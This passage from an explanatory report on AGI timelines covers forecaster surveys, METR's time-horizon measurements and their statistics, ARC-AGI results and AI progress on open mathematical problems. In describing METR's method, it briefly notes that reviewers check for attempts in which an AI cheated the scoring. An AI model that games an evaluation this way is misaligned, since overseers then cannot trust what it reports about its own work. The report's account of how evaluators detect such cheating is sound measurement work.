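| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Even this group underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached an annual rate of $30.4 billion, not the $16 billion they expected. They also answered the HLMI question, in almost exactly the wording that Grace and colleagues had used, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The AI authors surveyed in 2023 had said 2047. So a change of respondents and a little more than a year of progress moved the date 17 years earlier, with hardly any change in the definition.

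Their success at forecasting benchmarks is not good evidence that HLMI will arrive by 2030, though. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

### Metaculus and individual forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts. The stricter of its two best-known AGI questions requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do very well on sets of exam questions and programming problems. The weaker question requires no robotics. Assembling a model car is irrelevant to most definitions of AGI. Neither question requires a system to learn a job over several months, so System X, given a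 good enough robot, might pass the stricter test and still need the same correction every day.

According to Sarma and colleagues, the median forecast on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. It didn't move steadily, since Grace and colleagues record a median of 2031 in 2025. Metaculus forecasts can change within days of a new model's release, whereas the survey of AI authors took two years to reach a journal. The site has a strong record on short-term questions, but that is weak evidence that it can predict an event with no precedent.

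Individual forecasts can change even faster. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that AGI was five to ten years away. He defined it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans, including the ability to invent something like general relativity or a new genre of art, along with physical skill. By about the end of May his estimate was "2030 plus or minus a year", as Marcus (2026) points out in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. In October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it would take two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

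Hassabis doesn't seem to have reached his estimate of two to three years by lowering his standard for AGI. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) still gives his definition as the full range of human cognitive abilities. It also describes his "Einstein Test", in which a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity by itself. But his estimate is hard to compare with a survey because it comes without a probability, so it could be a best guess or a near-certainty. Tom's Guide adds that Hassabis has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists pay attention.

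Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, estimates 2028 for minimal AGI and about 2031 to 2034 for full AGI. Full AGI is much closer to what Hassabis describes, so the two agree less about 2028 than they seem to. Amodei's forecasts have been steadier. In January 2025 he expected AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years, and in January 2026 he expected Nobel-level performance in many fields within one to two years. Both windows end around the start of 2028.

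| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2026 | Nobel-level work in many fields | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Legg | September 2026 | Thinking tasks that typical people can do | 50% by 2028 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Every human cognitive ability | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | The site's own list of tests | Median about 2033 |
| AI authors | October 2023 | Every task, physical ones included | 50% by 2047 |
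| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | Top-tenth performance in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if this century |

Definitions don't explain these dates, because the most demanding definitions don't have the latest dates. Hassabis has one of the highest bars in the table and one of the earliest dates, and the panel's definition allows gaps that his doesn't. The people who expect AGI soonest run AI companies or helped to found one. They see models before release, and they benefit when investors believe AGI is close. The table doesn't show whether this access or this incentive explains their early dates.

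### What definitions leave unexplained

Marcus accepts the definition that Hassabis gave in January and is sure that nobody will meet it this decade. Their dispute is therefore about AI itself, and agreeing on terms would not end it. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions account for much, but not all, of the apparent disagreement in the field. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still arrive at very different dates.

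Most of the remaining disagreement over dates appears to be about whether today's methods are enough. Some researchers expect larger models, more data and modest improvements in technique to lead to AGI, usually by the early 2030s. They point out that performance has improved predictably with computing power over several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for that to stop at any particular size. Others expect these methods to stop improving before they reach AGI. Yann LeCun, for example, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and can't plan, and that a different design is necessary. In 2024 he thought human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer. People who share his doubts give dates from the 2030s to well beyond the 2050s.

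Data is part of this dispute. By one estimate, sometime between 2026 and 2032 AI companies will run out of high-quality public text written by humans. This shortage matters a great deal if models need new human writing to improve, but much less if they can learn from text that other models generate or from practising on problems with checkable answers.

Forecasters also disagree about how fast AI would improve itself, and that speed affects how much definitions matter. Going from Legg's minimal AGI to full AGI might take only months if self-improvement were fast, but a decade or more if it were slow. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, who take fast self-improvement seriously, moved their dates for automated coding earlier. Sarma and colleagues' third source of disagreement, how quickly businesses adopt AI, affects forecasts of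 economic change much more than forecasts of capability.

Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence on current methods would come from models whose training costs $10 billion or more. Both sides expect such models to score higher on existing benchmarks, so higher scores alone would do little to show which side is right. The useful test would be whether the models can also handle long problems unlike anything in their training. Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters whose disagreement ordinary benchmarks can't resolve. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. They differ mainly in how much progress towards AGI they infer from a benchmark score.

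## METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete

METR, the nonprofit whose results the Forecasting Research Institute's panel tried to predict, measures AI ability by how long tasks take skilled people. If an AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours, it has a 50% time horizon of two hours. People already measure work in time, whereas an employer can't tell from a benchmark score of 41% which work to hand over to an AI.

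METR has about 30 staff in Berkeley, California, and is funded mainly by philanthropy, though AI companies give it free computing. Its chart of time horizons has been unusually influential for the work of such a small group. In April 2026, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described AI companies trying to beat one another's scores and Wall Street investors studying the chart for signs that the boom was tapering off. METR's own employees are more cautious. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, has said that people are "reading too much into the graph", the journalist Derek Thompson reports.

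### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. In outline:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check.
2. It pays professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
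3. It gives the AI the necessary tools and six attempts at each task. Reviewers then look for attempts in which the AI cheated the scoring.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time people need.
5. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The average in the second step is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow tester. If three testers take 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean of their times is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 70.

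The curve is logistic, meaning S-shaped and confined between 0% and 100%, and METR fits it to the logarithm of human time. If t is the time people need for a task and h is the AI's 50% horizon, then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

The number b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success whatever the value of b. It gives an 80% chance when t is h divided by 4^(1/b).

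Suppose an AI solves 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours. A curve with h = 1 hour and b = 1 passes through all three points. The AI's 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. The formula predicts that it will solve about 6% of 16-hour tasks. If success fell more slowly as tasks got longer, with b = 0.5, the 50% horizon would still be an hour but the 80% horizon would be under four minutes.

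All these hours are human working time. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person at the tasks it completes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for two hours. The 41 hours that Astra spent attacking a web browser were machine time, so they can't be placed on METR's chart. METR also counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than a 1,000-hour task. A multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

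Task length is a plausible measure of difficulty because AI agents often seem to have the knowledge for each step but struggle to string many steps together, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains. But the measure is imperfect. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 analysis of METR's results, notes that some tasks people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, and that AI quickly does some tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

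### The measurements so far

METR published its first results in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. It estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its estimates in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The table gives the version 1.1 figures for five models and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

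| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1¾ hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1¼ to 3⅓ hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3½ hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5⅓ hours | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

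The intervals widen towards the bottom because METR has few long tasks. Version 1.1 included 31 that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. Between the two versions, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one edition of GPT-4 fell by 57%, largely because METR had changed its tasks.

These revisions affected the estimated growth rate as well:

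| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. So the choice of starting year matters more than the choice of tasks, and people who quote "the METR trend" can mean very different speeds. The commonly quoted doubling time of four months roughly matches version 1.1's estimate for the period since 2023.

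METR's task set has too few hard tasks to measure Opus 4.6 precisely. To find where an AI's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks the AI can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. An AI with a 40-hour horizon would then get similar results to one with a 12-hour horizon. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical accident.

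On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks. The benchmark had saturated in the middle of its scale, rather than at 100% as benchmarks usually do.

### Cotra's forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a well-known forecaster of AI progress who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and slightly less than two doublings in a year would bring the record to somewhat less than 20. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Cotra had to revise the forecast almost as soon as it was public.

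On 20 February, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours. Going from 5 hours to 12 is 1.3 of the 2.3 doublings needed to reach 24, and ten months of the year remained. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, dated 5 March, Cotra called the forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

The interval around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 went as low as 5.3 hours, about the same as the best estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement at that point could not by itself rule out that the horizon had barely increased. Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally. The case for revising the forecast was that the new model could do many of the long tasks, whatever its exact horizon.

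### Two statistical checks

Two outside groups have reanalysed METR's data, and their results support the trend more than the estimates for individual models. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between testers could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

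If every human time were too long by the same factor, every point on the chart would be too high by that factor, and the line would keep its slope on a logarithmic scale. An error of 2.3 times would shift the line by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a four-month doubling time. The slope would change if the errors depended on task length. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, in which METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. An average professional might then need 16 hours for a task that METR lists at eight, and the true trend would be steeper than the published one.

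METR's formula assumes that doubling the time a task takes humans always adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two Berkeley statisticians, drops this assumption and refits the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

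GPT-4 was near the start of that easy stretch in 2023, so some of the rapid growth since then may have been easier to achieve. But the easy stretch can't explain the latest growth, because o1 was already beyond it in December 2024, with a horizon that Lee puts at 40 minutes. Opus 4.5 reached eight times that horizon within a year, which is three doublings at a little under four months each.

### From 12 hours to a month

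A working month is about 167 hours (2,000 hours a year divided by 12). To reach that from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 13.9, or about 3.8 doublings. Counting from February 2026, that would take about 15 months, until May 2027, if the horizon doubles every four months, and about 27 months, until spring 2028, if it doubles every seven.

The uncertainty about the starting point matters nearly as much as the growth rate:

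| Starting horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours (bottom of the interval) | 5.0 | 20 months | 35 months |
| 12 hours (best estimate) | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 66 hours (top of the interval) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |

Kwa and colleagues had made a similar calculation in 2025, estimating that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if their results carried over to real software work. The time horizon of o3 was 110 minutes, so reaching a month would take 6.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would happen in early 2029. Models released over the next year brought that date forward, mainly because the horizon was growing faster than the long-run trend.

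The same method gives a later date if AI must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching a month would take 5.8 doublings, or 23 months at the faster rate, so an AI that started from Mythos's level in spring 2026 would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by about spring 2028. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, and that length is the only thing that makes month-long tasks harder than shorter ones. METR had no month-long tasks to test the second assumption.

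### The update of November 2026

METR replaced its saturated tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds some tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that are more open-ended.

On the tasks that a computer can check, the exponential trend continues. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours, the horizon grew by 1.7 doublings in the seven months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Astra, or one every four months. That matches the faster extrapolation well, though METR used different tasks for the two estimates. A 40-hour horizon is also near the top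 of the range that Cotra gave for the end of the year. A working month is two doublings longer, so at 3.6 months per doubling, a model released in spring 2027 would reach it.

The results were different on open-ended tasks, which METR chose because they matter for automating AI research. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing a report in MIT Technology Review. METR is in a good position to judge the designs because it creates such evaluations itself.

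In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. METR had used a similar exercise in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release on a dataset of conceptual arguments that people had rated (METR, 2026). This skill is relevant to machine learning research because researchers often have to compare two arguments for a line of work before any experiment can settle which is right.

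Models are improving at judgement too. METR described their evaluation designs from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", and newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". A design can apparently meet that bar and still be of no use to METR's staff. Two verbal ratings are not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

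Part of the gap comes from how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises a task many times and receives a reward when it succeeds. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer immediately. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then. Kapoor, who had found that expert reviewers rejected papers by AI agents, was not surprised by METR's results and welcomed the more creative tests.

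Human time also becomes a poor measure of difficulty for this kind of work. An experienced scientist might see in ten minutes that a project isn't worth pursuing, while a beginner might work on it for a month without realizing that. METR would have to list judging the project as a ten-minute task, alongside debugging exercises that AI has been able to do for years.

### Tidy tasks and untypical testers

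Even for software, critics say that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. The goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was done well. METR largely accepts this. It found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. It describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project.

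METR defends its measure by arguing that the direction of the trend is more general than the level. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, though with very different horizons, and concedes that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI has a 12-hour horizon in software, a horizon a thousand times shorter in another occupation would be 43 seconds. At a doubling every four months, that horizon would take more than three years to reach 12 hours. The delay could be even longer for real company work, where Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds horizons far below those on METR's chart.

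In *Against the METR graph*, written for Transformer, Nathan Witkin objects to the testers as well as the tasks. He argues that METR timed few people and that they are not representative. METR replies that the testers are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This answers a worry that they were amateurs, but it does little to address their small number and confirms that they are unusual. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because its testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the same work every day.

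If an insider needs one hour for a task that took METR's tester three, an AI with a three-hour horizon can replace only an hour of the insider's work. This is a serious problem for converting horizons into jobs or wages, but less so for comparing models, since they are tested on the same tasks and measured against the same human times.

### The 50% bar

Few employers would keep a programmer who failed half of their assignments. Reliability is Marcus's main objection to the chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, which he wrote in May 2026 in response to people alarmed by Mythos's result. Some had said that Mythos "broke" the chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%.

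In METR's original estimates, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* adds that the 80% figure was about the same as for older models, even though Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%.

METR found that an AI's chances of success on repeated attempts at a task are not independent, which limits how much retrying can make up for unreliability. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise its success rate to about two thirds at most. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. Retrying also helps only where someone can recognise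 the successful attempt, which is easy for code with good tests and hard for most other work.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and the answer would depend heavily on the method and on a few faulty tasks. For example, the figures for Opus 4.5 imply a value of about 0.58 for b in METR's formula, which puts the 99% horizon at seven seconds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* examines a different and equally simple assumption, that the AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its success rate has a half-life. With the same 50% horizon, this assumption puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes. It also puts the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half, far above the 27 minutes that METR found, so it describes this model badly. Still, the two estimates of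 the 99% horizon differ by a factor of more than 30, and neither rests on any measurement near 99%.

METR also argues that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Opus 4.5 was an exception, but 80% horizons soon caught up, rising about sevenfold in a few months, from 27 minutes to Mythos's 3 hours. Marcus is right that the 50% chart greatly overstates what a company can safely delegate. But if the rates do stay similar, a stricter standard only delays the date when AI reaches each task length. That doesn't answer his separate objection that the chart covers software development and "not general intelligence".

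### No time horizon equals AGI

People who use the chart to forecast AGI have to choose which horizon counts as AGI, and there is no natural choice under METR's definition. A horizon of eight hours, a month or a year would not mean that AI can do everything a person does in that time, because the tasks are mostly in software and machine learning, their lengths are based on a worker new to the project, and they exclude work that can't be scored automatically.

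An AI that could do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, because its value is finite at every date. But if the horizon followed a hyperbolic curve, proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is some future date, it would become infinite at T, and the curve would give a predicted date for AGI. METR tried a hyperbolic curve on the models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. The data from those years therefore gave no sign of such a date, though hyperbolic growth could begin later if AI sped up its own development.

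Forecasters can instead use a very long task as an approximate threshold. A working life is about 80,000 hours, which is 8.9 doublings beyond a working month. Choosing a working life instead of a month makes the forecast three years later if the doubling time is four months, and just over five years later if it is seven months. This difference is small compared with the 69-year gap between the answers to the two questions in the 2023 survey. But METR could not test the longer threshold, because that would require timing a person on a task that takes a whole career.

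METR's measure does not cover learning on the job, whichever length one picks, because METR starts every attempt afresh and writes tasks that need no knowledge of earlier ones. System X's poor memory would therefore not lower its score.

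## Reasoning tests and the solving of open mathematical problems

METR's tasks leave out learning, which is almost all that François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure. Each puzzle has its own rule that the solver has to discover, so knowing the answers to other puzzles doesn't help much. Mathematics is a less artificial test of reasoning, and during 2026 AI progressed from contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis.

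### The three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet released the first version of the ARC puzzles in 2019, when he also defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the foundation that runs the tests, two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle.

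Version 2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, which may interact or depend on context. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the test therefore doesn't mean that a single person could solve every puzzle.

Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win.

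AI models took less time to reach high scores on each new version of the ARC-AGI test. An early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on version 1 in December 2024, five years after that test's release. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 within 16 months of the test's release, and Astra scored 99.9% on version 3 just over five months after the test's release. Spending explains some of the speed. The best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest for version 2 scored only 24%, but ARC Prize put the cost of that team's entry at $0.20 a puzzle.

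The foundation's results page lists many models' scores on all three versions:

| Model | Date (2026) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
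| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, tie on version 1 and are about two points apart on version 2, but on version 3 one scores 28 times as much as the other. Someone who took the grid puzzles as a measure of general reasoning would have expected the two models to be about equally good at the games. The page doesn't include how ARC Prize set up each run of version 3, and differences in setup could account for part of the gap.

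### Astra's two scores

The setup mattered for Astra. ARC Prize's Standard setup is the same for every company's model and lets a model keep only its own written notes from one move to the next. The other setup uses OpenAI's own software, which preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

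| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Astra kept its reasoning, extra effort hardly changed its score. With notes only, even maximum effort left it 34 points below its worst score with reasoning preserved. This suggests that Astra could usually work out the games but didn't retain what it had worked out. The notes-only run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, while the run with reasoning preserved that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. A notebook was one remedy for System X's inability to remember corrections, but Astra's lower score shows that a model with only notes can still lose much of what it has worked out.

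The higher score is the better comparison with people, because people remember their own reasoning between moves. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard setup, and now reports both scores.

To compare Astra with humans, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human median excludes people who didn't finish the level, so a typical person would have done worse than this baseline. ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

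By Chollet's definition this matters more than the score itself, though a count of moves ignores everything Astra picked up in training.

### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched version 3 of its test, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. Unlike nearly all work, the test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect.

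The test is much better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. A system that can't learn a game that ordinary people learn in minutes lacks a human ability, but it may learn the game and still lack many others. The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet are better at confirming AGI than at ruling it out.

ARC Prize can keep writing a new test whenever AI passes the old one until nobody can think of anything that people learn easily and AI doesn't. Legg's test for minimal AGI ends in much the same way. Having this end point makes the approach less open to the complaint that ARC Prize will never admit that AI has reached AGI. The complaint will have more force if the next tests evaluate recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, an idea ARC Prize is exploring. Most people can't do either, so a model that failed could still match an ordinary person.

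### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to early postdoctoral level. Tier 4, added in 2025, consists of about 50 research-level problems that can take a specialist weeks. At launch, no model could solve more than 2% of the problems. The best score on the first three tiers was 40.7% at the end of 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, and the AGI Society lists this result among its evidence.

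Every FrontierMath problem has a known answer, so around the beginning of 2026 Epoch AI started a benchmark of problems that nobody had solved. Epoch AI wrote in its *FrontierMath* announcement that AI would probably solve some of them soon. It also had mathematicians sort the problems by significance, because AI had already settled a few minor questions whose value was hard to judge.

### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

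In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who follows AI closely, judged that models could solve problems at about the level of a math contest. Alberto Romero notes in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this was out of date within four months. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be the same distance apart. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by late July.

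OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September took thousands of AI agents 88 hours. On 6 October the company published results on 372 more open problems, each of which took much less computing, about three hours of OpenAI's ordinary paid service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

The model made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, or 9%. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of these results were full solutions, about 6% of the problems posed, and most of the rest settled special cases. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14. A model that solves nearly all of FrontierMath can evidently still fail on most open problems, and a saturated benchmark does not measure this gap. A list of the failures would show whether they cluster in particular fields,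 but OpenAI did not release one, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis was resolved on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that a standard formula estimates this number to within about 1.1 million.

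Levent Alpöge and Claude started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me". He admitted that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

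Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem proved is actually the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to establish that separately. Lean's users did so in a day. Dozens of them compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies both the statement and the proof as correct. The result was therefore confirmed before anyone had understood the proof, which is rarely possible in other fields for a discovery this important.

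### Thirty-two problems in six months

A few spectacular proofs could give a false impression of the whole field, so the blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Between June and early December 2026, AI systems, or people working with them, resolved 32. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

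An older estimate of the normal pace is similar. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020) found that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half are still open a century after someone proposes them. At that rate, 100 open problems would yield about one solution every year and a half, so the count of 32 in six months is roughly 90 times the normal pace.

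Mentions measure how much attention a problem gets, which is only loosely related to how hard it is. AI companies also have a reason to aim at famous problems, so AI may be solving less famous ones more slowly. But generations of mathematicians had tried the famous ones, so AI can't have succeeded merely because nobody had tried before.

The Erdős and Jacobian results both refuted conjectures, but djbinder found no support for the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The suspicion was natural because one counterexample refutes a general claim and a computer can search for it quickly, while a proof has to cover every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was 21%, though the two AI counts may include some of the same results.

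Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the problem to watch, more often than any other, so the worry that AI had been solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it doesn't apply here.

### What a mathematician could have known in 2025

A number theorist choosing a thesis topic in 2025 for a student who would finish in 2029 could have found AGI forecasts ranging from about 2027 to 2047, none of which referred to number theory. Even an accurate date would have misled her if she had assumed that her field was safe until then, because AI could prove a major conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis while still failing most definitions of AGI.

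It was also easy to mistake success on a reasoning test for AGI. In *Grant Sanderson*, Dwarkesh Patel recalls asking Sanderson, a maths educator, three years earlier whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. AI has since reached gold-medal standard, and most jobs have not changed.

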